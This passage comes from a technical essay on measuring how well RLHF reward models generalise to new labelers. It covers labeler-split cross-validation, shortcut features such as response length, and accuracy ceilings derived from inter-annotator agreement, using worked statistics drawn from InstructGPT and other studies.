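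The 80.4% average also doesn't show whether the errors are concentrated in contested comparisons. In the different-tastes version, the model is 90% accurate on uncontested comparisons and 0.6 × 0.90 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 58% accurate on contested ones. In the less-care version, it is 80.4% accurate on both.

In real populations, some people will be careless and also have different tastes. A bigger problem is that labelers' errors may not be independent. If careless labelers all chose the longer response whenever they got tired, they would often agree with each other, and a personalized model could learn the pattern, which would make their carelessness look like a taste.

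### What InstructGPT's agreement rates count against

The different-tastes version has a consequence that can be compared with InstructGPT. Two randomly chosen unscreened labelers belong to the same group 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), and then they agree on 82% of comparisons. The other 48% of pairs are mixed. A mixed pair agrees on 82% of uncontested comparisons but on only 18% of contested ones, where exactly one of them has to err (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). That averages 0.7 × 0.82 + 0.3 × 0.18 = 62.8%. The agreement rate among unscreened labelers is therefore

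0.52 × 0.82 + 0.48 × 0.628 = 72.8%

while screened labelers agree 82% of the time. In the less-care version, the rate among unscreened labelers is lower still, at 0.804² + 0.196² = 68.5%. InstructGPT had the reverse, with more agreement among unscreened labelers (77.3%) than among training labelers (72.6%).

This is some evidence against the view both that OpenAI's screen removed a large minority of careless or dissenting people and that the unscreened labelers were a fair sample of the pool before screening. The evidence is weak if the two groups judged different comparisons or worked from different instructions, which they may have.

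The higher rate doesn't rule out different tastes either. If all the unscreened labelers came from the 40% group in the different-tastes version, they would agree with each other exactly as often as screened labelers do, but the reward model's accuracy on them would be only 66%. No mix of the two groups in that version gives an agreement rate above 82%, so the example can't explain why InstructGPT's unscreened labelers agreed more. Something else must have raised their rate or lowered the screened labelers' rate, and it could easily have hidden a difference in taste or care.

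### Agreement that comes from the instructions

Even if a reward model accurately predicts the choices of a perfect sample of the public, a developer could be wrong to infer that people share the same preferences. Labelers may, for example, choose alike because they are following the same rules.

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2021) reports an experiment that separates the effect of rules from the effect of labelers' beliefs. The researchers randomly assigned 60 people to three groups of 20 and had each group decide which of 200 posts were hateful. The group meant to give its own views agreed 73.9% of the time on average, while the group with detailed guidelines agreed 93.7% of the time. Fleiss' kappa, a measure on which 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.20 for the first group and 0.78 for the second. A control group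 that had the same question as the guidelines group and a short definition of hate speech, but no detailed guidelines, had a kappa of only 0.15.

Because people were assigned at random, the groups probably held a similar range of beliefs about hate speech. The guidelines led people to apply a common standard instead of their own. A model trained on ten people from the guidelines group would probably predict the other ten's labels very well, but that wouldn't show a consensus about hate speech. Labelers who compare chatbot responses usually have looser rules, so the effect on them may be smaller.

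Ouyang and colleagues suspect that InstructGPT hedged too much partly because they told labelers to reward epistemic humility, meaning openness about uncertainty. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT responded that the outcome couldn't be predicted accurately and listed the factors it might depend on. A reward model that favored such hedging would do well on new labelers who had the same instruction, even if few of them would want that answer for themselves.

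Instructions can influence the test data as well as the training data. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) studied 14 datasets that crowdworkers had written for testing language models. In one dataset, about 36% of the example questions in the instructions asked for a name in similar words, and so did about 59% of the questions the workers wrote. Across the datasets, the most common pattern from the instructions appeared in 59% of training items and 62% of test items. Models trained on the full data did better on test items with the pattern. Smaller models averaged 56.4 out of 100 on those items and 52.4 on the others, and larger models averaged 54.8 and 53.4. These were old models, and the workers were writing questions, not comparing responses. But an ordinary test on new items would have overestimated the models' ability, because the new items came from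 the same instructions.

Munir and colleagues describe data workers who give the answer they think the client wants, because an honest but unusual answer could cost them money. Two such workers can agree on a response that neither of them prefers.

A developer could measure the influence of instructions by randomly splitting unscreened labelers into two groups, giving one the full instructions and asking the other only which response they prefer. If the reward model predicts the instructed group's choices much better, it has learned the instructions at least as much as anyone's preferences.

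### Shortcuts that many people share

People who want different things from a response may still be swayed by the same superficial features, most obviously length. *BA-DPO* (2026) analyzes MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowd workers and experts judged 10,461 comparisons. In 58.7% of the judgments, one response had at least one and a half times as many words as the other, and the longer response won 73% of those. A rule that picked the longer response in these cases and guessed in the others would be right about 0.587 × 0.73 + 0.413 × 0.50 = 63.5% of the time, using only word counts. It would be just as accurate for another group of labelers who favored longer responses to the same degree.

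*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) compared what people said they wanted in a survey with how they rated actual responses. Their ratings were most strongly associated with length, which the survey hadn't asked about. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) had already found that reward models' scores were strongly correlated with length in experiments on three kinds of preference data: human labels, votes on technical forums and automatically generated preferences. This shared correlation is not a good reason to conclude that the three sources share a set of values.

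*Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports a weaker effect of length. In its data, preferred responses were only slightly longer on average, and length alone couldn't separate them from rejected ones. The size of the effect probably depends heavily on which responses are being compared.

It is also hard to tell whether a preference for longer responses is a shortcut, because a longer response may contain more of what the person asked for. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), the researchers generated responses at several intended levels of quality, and the better response was also the longer one in 99.3% of comparisons. People chose it 66.9% of the time. The researchers then had returning annotators judge pairs again with the length difference reversed, but concluded that their analysis still couldn't separate a bias toward length from a preference for substance. *compar:IA* (2026), which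 describes a public site where the French government collects preferences between chatbots, argues that many effects of length and style reflect how people judge and aren't labeling errors. On that view, a reward model that favors longer responses may be predicting a real and widely shared tendency. But we can learn little from that tendency about whether people agree on accuracy, caution or politics.

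Reward models can also exaggerate such tendencies. *WorldPM* (2025) found that the models' predictions correlated more strongly with style than people's choices did. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) found that people chose the response with list-like formatting 65.5% of the time when only one of the two responses in a training set used it. They then rewrote responses to exaggerate one feature at a time, such as length, jargon or vagueness, while keeping the rest as similar as possible. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. The exaggerated features had a slight negative correlation with people's choices (−0.12 on average) but a clear positive correlation with a reward model's choices (+0.36), and the models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs.

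Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025) call this shortcut learning in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*. A reward model that relies on a shortcut is accurate on data like its training data but much less accurate where the shortcut no longer correlates with the preferred response. A test on held-out labelers usually uses new labelers but the same kind of responses, so the shortcut still works. To detect it, the developer has to change the responses too, for example by including pairs of equal length and pairs where the better response is shorter.

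### Preferences the model had before training

Developers usually build a reward model from a language model, so it may favor some responses before training on any comparisons. If many people like those responses, the reward model will predict new labelers' preferences fairly well for reasons that have little to do with its training labelers.

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) show in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* that these starting tendencies can survive preference training. They trained reward models from two language models, Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma, using the same comparisons and settings, and had them score every possible one-word answer to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. The Llama versions ranked words about individual achievement and freedom higher, and the Gemma versions ranked words about love and relationships higher. With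 a dataset of about 77,000 comparisons, the difference narrowed early in training and then stopped narrowing. With around 100,000 or more comparisons from another dataset, it largely disappeared. But reward models built on a third language model, Qwen, still differed from both after 100,000 comparisons, and a pair of Llama and Gemma reward models that other researchers had trained by a different method differed strikingly after more than 630,000.

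The experiments don't measure accuracy on held-out labelers, and scores for single words may be a poor guide to how a model judges whole responses. Still, Christian and colleagues found these differences among reward models that performed similarly on RewardBench, a standard test. Two models with similar accuracy may therefore have learned different preferences, and may have learned some of them from a source other than the labelers.

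Ouyang and colleagues tried three starting points for InstructGPT's reward model and got similar results, but all three were versions of GPT-3, so they would have shared whatever tendencies GPT-3 had. It would be more informative to train reward models from unrelated language models on the same comparisons, then see which responses held-out labelers prefer where the models disagree. It would also help to measure how accurately each model predicts those labelers' choices after training on only a small fraction of the comparisons. If it is nearly as accurate then as after full training, the training labelers' preferences can't explain much of the fully trained model's accuracy.

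## Splitting the data by labeler

A developer may already have all the data needed to test whether a reward model has learned more than the habits of its training labelers. The usual method is cross-validation, in which each part of the data, called a fold, is held out once. For this test, each fold contains all the comparisons by one group of labelers, as in InstructGPT's five-group experiment, rather than the random sample of comparisons used in ordinary cross-validation.

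### The procedure

1. Keep an identifier for each labeler. Without identifiers, a developer can only split the comparisons at random, and may mistake accuracy on familiar people for accuracy on new ones. The identifiers can be anonymous. As Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, this isn't much to ask, since the developer had the information when it collected the data.
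2. Assign whole labelers to folds, with about the same number of comparisons in each. If a labeler's comparisons are in both the training data and the test data, the model can learn that person's habits, and its accuracy on supposedly new people will be too high.
3. Keep each prompt on one side of the split. Otherwise the model can predict a new labeler's choice from other people's choices on the same prompt.
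4. Train on the same number of comparisons in every condition. A model trained on four of five folds has a fifth less data than one trained on all five, and the effect of having less data can look like a failure to generalize.
5. Set aside some comparisons by the training labelers, then score the same trained model on these and on the held-out labelers' comparisons. The difference is the held-out gap. Reusing the training comparisons would inflate it through memorization. Scoring two different models would mix the gap with chance differences between training runs.
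6. Repeat the test with a random split of the same size. Without this baseline, a developer could blame new labelers for errors that the model would make on any new comparisons.

The second step matters because models learn about individual annotators. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to predict how particular annotators would rate texts for qualities such as politeness and offensiveness. Adding the annotator's identifier to the input made the predictions much more accurate when the same annotators appeared in the training and test data, but barely improved them for new annotators.

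Some folds will contain harder comparisons than others, which distorts the gap in any single fold. Over a full rotation of five folds, each group is held out once and used for training four times, so these differences largely cancel in the average gap. But they still make the five individual gaps vary more.

### Prompts on both sides

*Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (Henderson, Omoomi et al., 2025) shows how misleading shared prompts can be. The data come from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. About 13,000 commenters gave 212,000 verdicts on 21,000 posts, or roughly ten per post. The researchers trained models to predict individual verdicts and split the data in three ways.

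| Split | Are the commenters new? | Are the posts new? | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | not necessarily | not necessarily | about 86% |
| By commenter | yes | not necessarily | about 85.5% |
| By post | not necessarily | yes | about 67% |

The first two rows show that the models predict people outside the training pool almost as well as people they were trained on, but this holds mainly for posts where the models had already learned other people's verdicts. On new posts, their accuracy was nearly 20 points lower, slightly worse than always answering that the poster had done nothing wrong, which would be right about 70% of the time.

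None of the three splits tests new commenters on new posts. Henderson and colleagues explain that the same people had commented on so many of the same posts that separating both would mean discarding a large part of the data. The cost is easy to calculate for an idealized dataset in which every labeler judges every prompt. Suppose the developer holds out a fifth of the labelers and a fifth of the prompts:

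| | Training prompts | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Training labelers | 64% of comparisons, for training | 16%, for testing |
| Held-out labelers | 16%, unused | 4%, for testing |

Only 16% of the comparisons go unused, and the two test sets contain the same prompts, so the held-out labelers can't have had harder ones. But the developer trains on 64% of the comparisons instead of 80%, and has few left for testing held-out labelers. *The shape of individual differences in judgment* (2026) describes a test of this kind, in which models are trained on one group's judgments of one set of items and tested on new people's judgments of new items.

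Pairs from the same ranking can also create a false gap between training and held-out labelers. Suppose a training labeler ranks response A above B and B above C. If the training data include A over B and B over C, the model will almost certainly also score A above C. A developer who sets aside random pairs for step 5 will therefore overestimate accuracy on the training labelers, but not on the held-out ones, whose rankings are absent from the training data. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues found that comparisons from one ranking were very correlated, and that the reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data when they shuffled all the pairs together.

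Near-duplicates are harder to remove than exact repeats. Ouyang and colleagues filtered out prompts that shared a long opening, and in their main datasets they kept each customer's prompts together in either the training or the test data. They don't say whether they also did this when splitting by labeler. OpenAI had only one contractor label most comparisons, so splitting by labeler would have separated most prompts automatically, but two labelers might still have judged similar prompts from the same customer.

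A developer can't correct for overlap by subtracting a standard amount. *Spend Classification Without Leakage* (2026), a study of software that sorts purchases into categories, found that repeated items inflated most models' accuracy by 0.8 to 8.6 points. The method that copied the label of the most similar past item gained the most. Reward models may differ in the same way, so the developer has to test on new prompts. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a set of test questions for reward models, uses new prompts written by people, but most earlier tests reused prompts from well-known evaluations.

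### A precedent with people who wrote the examples

Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, tested models on new annotators in three language datasets:

- OpenBookQA has 5,457 multiple-choice questions that 84 people wrote from scientific facts.
- CommonsenseQA has 11,096 multiple-choice questions by 132 people.
- MNLI has 402,517 examples by 380 people. Each person read a sentence and wrote another that followed from it, contradicted it or did neither.

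The researchers trained BERT, a 2018 language model, on most of each dataset and held out the examples written by either one of the five most prolific annotators or a set of five people who had each written only a few. They then compared the model's accuracy on these examples with its accuracy on a random split of the same size.

In OpenBookQA, accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower for all five sets of less prolific annotators. The largest drop is uncertain because those five people wrote only about 44 of the questions, but large drops in all five sets are hard to attribute to chance. Results for the other datasets were mixed, ranging from 9.5 points lower to 6.5 points higher in CommonsenseQA and from 4.6 points lower to 2.5 points higher in MNLI.

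A drop in accuracy could mean that the model hadn't learned an annotator's habits, or only that the annotator wrote hard questions. To separate these explanations, Geva and colleagues moved 10%, 20% or 30% of a prolific annotator's examples into the training data, and removed the same number of other examples to keep its size constant. If the annotator's questions were just hard, training on a few of them shouldn't help much. In OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, accuracy rose quickly by 10 to 20 points for all the prolific annotators, so the model hadn't learned something about how they wrote. In MNLI, accuracy barely changed, and the researchers concluded that the differences there were mostly due to difficulty.

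These annotators wrote the examples, but preference labelers mostly judge responses that a model wrote. BERT could often recognize an author from the text alone, especially in CommonsenseQA, whereas two chatbot responses contain no such trace of the person who will compare them. The gap for new preference labelers should therefore usually be much smaller than 23 points. *You Are What You Annotate* (2023) supports this with datasets in which people labeled texts for qualities such as humor and emotion. Its models, trained on 70% of the annotators and tested on the other 30%, lost little or no accuracy on most of these datasets, though one version did much worse at predicting new people's judgments of sentiment.

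Moving some of a person's examples into training is also less informative for a pooled reward model. Suppose 39 labelers prefer long responses and one held-out labeler prefers short ones. If all 40 supplied equal amounts of data, 30% of the held-out labeler's comparisons would make up less than 1% of the training data. The model's input also doesn't identify who will judge each comparison. Adding those examples would hardly improve its accuracy on that person's remaining comparisons, and the developer might wrongly conclude that those comparisons were just difficult.

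### Sorting labelers by a habit

Developers usually divide labelers into groups at random, which can hide a habit that is common in every group. If half of all labelers favor long responses, each group will probably contain some who do and some who don't. The model may then be equally accurate on training and held-out labelers, even though length strongly affects the choices of both.

In *Cascading Biases*, Malaviya, Bhatia and Yatskar (2022) compared groups of question writers chosen for taking shortcuts with groups chosen at random. They had 73 people write 1,225 reading-comprehension questions and looked for signs of shortcuts, such as spending little time, copying from the passage or listing the correct answer first. For each sign, they trained a model on questions by the third of writers who showed it most and tested it on the remaining questions. They also trained models on the same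 number of questions from randomly chosen writers, and on a random sample of questions regardless of writer.

Training on the shortcut-takers gave lower accuracy than training on random writers for six of the seven measures, by 0.6 to 3.5 points. On the measure that combined several signs, accuracy was 83.4% for the shortcut-takers and 86.9% for random writers. Part of this difference may be due to harder test questions, since the model trained on shortcut-takers was tested only on questions by writers who took fewer shortcuts. In Malaviya and colleagues' figures, the random groups of writers did about as well as the random samples, with an average difference of almost zero, although they present their results as confirming that models generalize poorly to new annotators.

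A screening test also sorts people by a trait, their agreement with the researchers, so the gap between random groups of screened labelers is a poor guide to the gap between screened and unscreened labelers, which could easily be larger. A developer who kept the screening scores could look for signs of this by training the reward model on labels from the highest scorers and testing it on labels from those who barely passed. If accuracy is clearly lower for the second group, it may well be lower still for people who failed.

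### More comparisons or more labelers?

Even a test set of eight thousand comparisons samples only eight people's tastes if eight people supplied them all. Barreto and colleagues' Proposition 1 formalizes this with a bound on how far an average over a sample of labelers can be from the average over the whole population.

Suppose a developer draws m labelers at random from a population, and each judges n comparisons. On each comparison, the reward model has a loss between 0 and 1. For pairwise accuracy, the loss is 0 if the model is right and 1 if it is wrong. Let L be the average loss over the whole population and L̂ the average loss in the data. For any fixed model, with probability at least 1 − δ,

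|L − L̂| ≤ (1/(3m)) × [g + √(g² + 18gm(W/n + B))], where g = ln(2/δ)

W is the variance within labelers, or how much the loss varies across one labeler's comparisons, averaged over labelers. B is the variance between labelers, or how much their average losses differ.

Collecting more comparisons per labeler reduces W/n but doesn't change B, so with a fixed number of labelers, the bound never reaches zero, however many comparisons each judges. Adding labelers reduces the effect of both variances, so the bound shrinks toward zero roughly in proportion to 1/√m, even if each labeler judges only one comparison.

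Barreto and colleagues use the bound to discuss training data for annotator-specific reward models, but the bound concerns a fixed model, so it applies equally well to a test set. Suppose a reward model is right on 70% of comparisons across the population, and its accuracy on individual labelers has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. Then B is 0.05² = 0.0025, and W is 0.7 × 0.3 − 0.0025 = 0.2075. The standard error, the typical size of the error in the measured accuracy, is √((W/n + B)/m).

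| Labelers | Comparisons each | Total comparisons | Standard error | Bound with 95% probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1,000 | 8,000 | 1.8 points | 31.5 points |
| 8 | 10,000 | 80,000 | 1.8 points | 31.5 points |
| 80 | 100 | 8,000 | 0.8 points | 4.1 points |
| 8,000 | 1 | 8,000 | 0.5 points | 1.4 points |

The bound is much larger than the standard error because it has to hold for every possible population with these variances. Collecting ten times as many comparisons from the same eight people barely changes either one, but spreading the original 8,000 comparisons over 80 people more than halves the standard error.

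For a fixed number of comparisons, the bound is lowest when each comparison comes from a different labeler. Barreto and colleagues acknowledge that this may not be feasible. Having only one comparison per labeler would also make the held-out gap impossible to measure, because the training labelers would have no other comparisons to test on. To measure the gap, a developer needs many labelers with several comparisons each.

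The bound also assumes that the developer draws labelers at random from the population of interest. If the labelers all had to pass a screening test, they aren't a random sample of the general public.

### How certain is a gap measured on five groups?

Suppose a developer runs the test with five groups of labelers and finds held-out gaps of 1, 2, 3, 3 and 5 percentage points. The mean is 2.8 and the standard deviation is 1.48, so the standard error of the mean is 1.48/√5 = 0.66. With five values, and so four degrees of freedom, a 95% interval extends 2.78 standard errors on either side of the mean. This gives 2.8 ± 1.8, or about 1.0 to 4.6 points, so the true gap could be almost negligible or nearly five points.

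Training each model again with new random seeds doesn't add any labelers. Suppose three seeds all give the same five gaps. If the developer treats the 15 results as independent, the interval shrinks to about 2.0 to 3.6 points, less than half its proper width. The developer should instead average the results over seeds within each group, then calculate the interval from the five averages. *The shape of individual differences in judgment* similarly averages over seeds for each rater before comparing models across raters. Orlikowski and colleagues' intervals come from 30 seeds, so they seem to reflect how much the results vary between training runs, not how much they would vary with other annotators.

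Even the interval of 1.0 to 4.6 is approximate, because the five gaps aren't fully independent. Any two of the five models share three of their four training groups.

InstructGPT's held-out gap was also 2.8 points, measured with five groups and three seeds. Accuracy was 72.4 ± 0.4% on training labelers and 69.6 ± 0.9% on held-out labelers. Ouyang and colleagues describe the error bars throughout their paper as 95% confidence intervals, which presumably covers these margins too, but they don't explain how the margins account for having only five groups. If the margins are correct and the two accuracies are independent, the 95% interval for the gap is about 1.8 to 3.8 points. If the researchers instead counted all 15 runs as independent and the seeds made no difference, as in the invented case, the interval should be about 0.4 to 5.2 points. Both calculations are approximate because the same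 models produced both accuracies. A gap of 5.2 points would be nearly a quarter of the models' advantage over random guessing on their training labelers, which is hard to describe as a small decrease.

A developer could get a better estimate from the same models by setting aside some of every labeler's comparisons and scoring them with all five models. For each labeler, four models will have trained on that person's other comparisons and one will not. The difference in accuracy between the four and the one is that labeler's held-out gap. Both accuracies are measured on the same comparisons, so the gap can't come from some labelers having harder comparisons than others. With OpenAI's 40 or so contractors, this would have produced about 40 gaps instead of five, though they wouldn't be fully independent, because labelers in the same group are held out from the same model.

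## Comparing accuracy with how far labelers agree

The held-out gap compares a reward model's accuracy on two groups of labelers, but it doesn't show whether either accuracy is good. An accuracy of 70% is poor if nearly everyone prefers the same responses, but it is the best any pooled reward model could do if every comparison divides people 70 to 30. To tell these cases apart, a developer has to estimate the accuracy ceiling, which is the highest pairwise accuracy any single scoring rule could reach given how much the labelers disagree.

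### Deriving the ceiling

The seven labelers of the wedding post split four to three, so a pooled reward model can match at most four of them.

More generally, suppose a share p of the labeler pool prefers the first of two responses. Two labelers drawn at random agree if both prefer the first response or both prefer the second, which happens with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

A model is right with probability p if it predicts the first response and 1 − p if it predicts the second, so the best single prediction is right with probability max(p, 1 − p).

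| Share preferring the first response | Two labelers agree | Best single prediction is right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 58% | 70% |
| 90% | 82% | 90% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

In the middle rows, the best prediction is right more often than two labelers agree, because it always matches the majority, while a randomly chosen labeler is sometimes in the minority. Accuracy can therefore exceed the agreement rate, though people often treat that rate as an upper limit.

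A developer usually knows only the average agreement rate over many comparisons, A. To get from A to a ceiling, let c be the chance that the best prediction is right on one comparison, and a the chance that two labelers agree on it. Then a = c² + (1 − c)², and solving for c gives

c = (1 + √(2a − 1))/2

The difference c − a equals (1 − c)(2c − 1), which is never negative because c is at least one half. So the ceiling is at least A. It equals A only if labelers are either unanimous (c = 1) or evenly divided (c = ½) on every comparison.

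The upper limit comes from the shape of the square root, which rises more and more slowly. For a given average agreement rate, any variation in agreement between comparisons lowers the average of c. The ceiling is therefore highest when every comparison is equally contested, and in general

A ≤ ceiling ≤ (1 + √(2A − 1))/2

If labelers agree 58% of the time, they might be unanimous on 16% of comparisons and evenly divided on the other 84%. The best possible model would then be right on 16% + 42% = 58% of comparisons. But labelers might instead divide 70 to 30 on every comparison, and the best possible model would then be right on 70%.

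### What InstructGPT's figures allow

The training labelers in Ouyang and colleagues' project agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, so the ceiling on a reward model's accuracy is between 72.6% and 83.6%. The upper figure is (1 + √(2 × 0.726 − 1)) / 2. The unscreened labelers agreed 77.3% of the time, so the ceiling for them is between 77.3% and 86.9%.

| Group | Agreement rate | Ceiling | Reward models' accuracy |
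|---|---|---|---|
| Training labelers | 72.6% | 72.6–83.6% | 72.4% |
| Screened held-out labelers | same pool as training labelers | 72.6–83.6% | 69.6% |
| Unscreened labelers | 77.3% | 77.3–86.9% | no figure |

The ceiling is lowest if the training labelers were unanimous on about 45% of comparisons and evenly divided on the rest. An accuracy of 72.4% would then be almost at the ceiling, and 69.6% would be three points below it. The ceiling is highest if every comparison divided the labelers about 84 to 16, in which case the two accuracies would be 11 and 14 points below it. On their training labelers, the reward models therefore achieved between two thirds and nearly all of the possible improvement over random guessing.

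The figures support the conclusion that the reward models predicted a training labeler's choices about as well as another training labeler's choices would have, provided that the accuracy and agreement rates come from similar comparisons. This holds wherever the ceiling on accuracy is.

The agreement rates and the reward models' accuracies may not come from similar comparisons, since the agreement rates could include easy comparisons from the evaluations of language models. If the reward models faced harder ones, the real ceiling on their accuracy was lower than the table suggests. Ties could have the opposite effect. Ouyang and colleagues dropped ties from the training data, and labelers probably marked them most often where the pool was closely divided. Labelers would have agreed more on the remaining comparisons, so the ceiling could even be above 83.6% if the agreement rate includes ties.

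It is also impossible to tell where in the range the ceiling was, because only one contractor labeled most of the comparisons. Even two or three labels on each wouldn't have been enough. If p is the probability that a labeler prefers the first response, two labelers agree with probability 1 − 2p(1 − p) and three are unanimous with probability 1 − 3p(1 − p). Either rate can be calculated from the other, so the third label adds no information about how p varies across comparisons. A fourth label adds a little, since four labelers would be unanimous on 52% of comparisons if the ceiling is at the low end and 49% if it is at the high end. With ten labelers, the figures are 45% and 17%, a difference large enough to detect even in a small sample. Many labels on a few hundred comparisons would therefore be more useful for estimating the ceiling than two labels on thousands.

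### Estimating a ceiling from five votes

In *TASTE*, Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) collected five votes on each pair of images. Two separate groups of five professional designers compared images from four image generators, using nine criteria such as typography and color harmony. Each criterion had 80 prompts and each prompt had six pairs of images, for 4,320 pairs in all. The designers voted 5–0 on 17.3% of pairs, 4–1 on 36.1% and 3–2 on 46.6%.

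Zhu and colleagues calculate two ceilings from these votes. They describe the first, the leave-one-out ceiling, as one designer's accuracy in predicting the majority of the other four. But the formula is the share of the five votes that went to the more popular image, averaged over all pairs:

0.173 × 1 + 0.361 × 0.8 + 0.466 × 0.6 = 74.1%

The second assumes a model that is always right on pairs with a decisive majority (five to nothing or four to one) and guesses on the rest:

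0.173 + 0.361 + 0.466 × 0.5 = 76.7%

Both formulas set too high a limit on how accurately a new designer's choices can be predicted. Five people can't divide evenly, so they produce a majority even if they all flip coins. For five coin-flippers, both formulas give a ceiling of 68.75%, although nobody can predict a coin flip correctly more than half the time. The first formula's ceiling is too high because it includes each designer's own choice in the majority they are compared with.

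Comparing each designer with the majority of the other four gives 50% agreement for the coin-flippers, as it should. For the real designers, it gives about 60%, counting half a point when the other four are tied. The 60% figure is probably a little low, because the majority of four people doesn't always match the majority of the wider profession.

The agreement rate gives another estimate. Two designers from the same group agreed on 57.6% of pairs, which puts the ceiling between 57.6% and 69.5%. The share of close votes narrows this further. If a pair of images divides designers p to 1 − p, five of them will vote three to two with probability 10p²(1 − p)². The mixes of easy and contested pairs that fit both the 57.6% agreement and the 46.6% of close votes have ceilings of about 63% to 69%. (This treats the designers as independent draws from a larger pool and ignores sampling error.)

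The best model that Zhu and colleagues trained on these data was 61.1% accurate, but that figure may overstate how close it came to the ceiling. They appear to have scored it on the majority vote, which can be easier to predict than one person's choice because some individual quirks cancel out. Given the vote splits, the model would match a single designer only about 56% of the time. On pairs where the designers voted unanimously, it was right just 65.3% of the time. Five designers will sometimes agree by luck, but not nearly often enough to explain why the model missed about a third of these pairs, so disagreement among designers can't be the main reason for its low accuracy.

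The highest accuracy a single scoring rule can reach may also be slightly lower than these calculations suggest. If most designers prefer image X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, no set of scores can match all three majorities. Zhu and colleagues found such cycles on 6% to 15% of prompts, depending on the criterion, compared with 21% for random rankings. With only five voters, many of the cycles could be due to chance. Their model that reached 61.1% examines both images together, so it can reproduce a cycle. Their best model that scores each image separately reached 58.3%.

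### Splitting the annotators

Using the same votes to estimate the accuracy ceiling and to score the model is circular. Chance variation in those votes affects both figures, and a model can appear to beat the ceiling because the estimate of the ceiling was too low.

In *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, Inoshita (2026) divides each item's annotators into two groups. Inoshita uses the first group's labels to estimate the ceiling on predictability and to build an ideal predictor, which always picks the label that seems most likely. The second group's labels are then used to score both this predictor and the real model. If the ideal predictor's score matches the estimated ceiling, the estimate is more credible. If the real model beats the ceiling by more than the statistical uncertainty, Inoshita treats this as a warning of a bad estimate or leaked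 test labels, not as a sign of superhuman ability.

Inoshita developed the method for models that recognize emotions in text. Splitting the annotators into groups removes the circularity, but the main dataset has an average of only 3.41 annotators per text, so each group often contains only one or two people. With so few labels, the result depends heavily on the statistical method used to correct for the small sample. Estimates of the share of one model's errors that no model could have avoided ranged from 38% to 103%, and a share above 100% is impossible. After checking the most conservative settings, Inoshita claims only that at least about 33% of the errors were unavoidable.

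The same approach would work for a reward model. A developer with ten labels on a comparison could take the majority label from five of them and check how often it matches the other five.

### Labelers who disagree with themselves

A ceiling based on agreement between labelers doesn't distinguish between kinds of disagreement. Two people who choose different responses may have lasting differences in taste, or one of them might have chosen differently on another day, like the careless labelers in the earlier example. Asking people to judge some comparisons twice helps separate the two.

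Suppose each labeler has their own probability q of choosing the first response on a given comparison. If they don't remember their earlier answer, they will repeat it with probability q² + (1 − q)². Let S be the average of this over labelers, and A the rate at which two different labelers agree on the same comparison. Then

S − A = 2 × (variance of q across labelers)

If labelers agree with themselves (S) no more often than with each other (A), they all have the same probability of choosing a given response, and any disagreement is due to inconsistency. If S is well above A, labelers differ in lasting ways, and an annotator-specific reward model could exceed the pooled ceiling by learning those differences. InstructGPT's training labelers agreed with each other about 73% of the time. If they had repeated their own choices at roughly the same rate, there would have been almost no lasting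 differences to learn. If they had repeated them 95% of the time, most of the disagreement would have come from lasting differences. Ouyang and colleagues don't report a repeat rate.

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for repeated judgments in PRISM, a dataset in which people rated chatbot responses on a 100-point scale. They started with 683 pairs of ratings in which the same person judged very similar exchanges, and kept the 136 whose scores differed by at least 15 points. Requiring identical prompts left 135 pairs, requiring identical responses left 65, and requiring the same chatbot left 44. The scores in these 44 pairs differed by 35 points on average. One person saw a chatbot answer "Hello" with a greeting and an offer of help, and rated the exchange 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

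People can contradict themselves about exactly the same text, but these data don't show how often they do. Ghafouri and colleagues selected all 44 pairs for being inconsistent, and they say the sample can't be used to estimate base rates. The 136 inconsistent pairs are 19.9% of the original 683, but not all of those pairs were exact repeats. In a robustness check at the same similarity threshold, they list 43,933 pairs and find 54.9% of them inconsistent, but they don't explain the discrepancy. The larger set may include different responses to the same prompt, which people could reasonably rate differently.

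Ghafouri and colleagues also read the 44 cases to work out what had gone wrong. They concluded that the person had no real preference in 25 cases and had formed one on the spot in 14. This is a matter of interpretation, as they admit, because a person with no preference and a person with a very unstable one can give the same ratings.

Consistency in ratings is also an imperfect guide to consistency in choices. Someone who scores every response 20 points lower on a bad day has rated inconsistently, but would still choose the same response in every comparison. To measure labelers' consistency for a reward model, a developer should have them repeat comparisons, ideally after enough time for them to forget their first answers, and with the order of the two responses swapped in some comparisons.

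Inconsistent labels do more damage in a test than in training. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) swapped the preferred and rejected responses in randomly chosen rows of four public datasets. They report that accuracy was unaffected until they had swapped 30% to 40% of the labels. That is generous, since with 30% swapped the models kept 79% to 95% of their best accuracy, but the models, which are now old and small, were still remarkably robust. Random errors in training data partly cancel out as long as most labels are right.

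Wrong labels in test data directly distort measured accuracy. If a reward model is right on 80% of comparisons and 30% of the test labels are swapped at random, its measured accuracy falls to 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62%. A model can therefore seem to generalize badly to a new group only because the people in that group are less consistent.

### Reading a drop on a new group

Before interpreting a drop in accuracy on new labelers, a developer should estimate the highest accuracy any model could reach on that group alone, given how often its members disagree. This requires several members of the group to label each comparison used to measure the reward model's accuracy.

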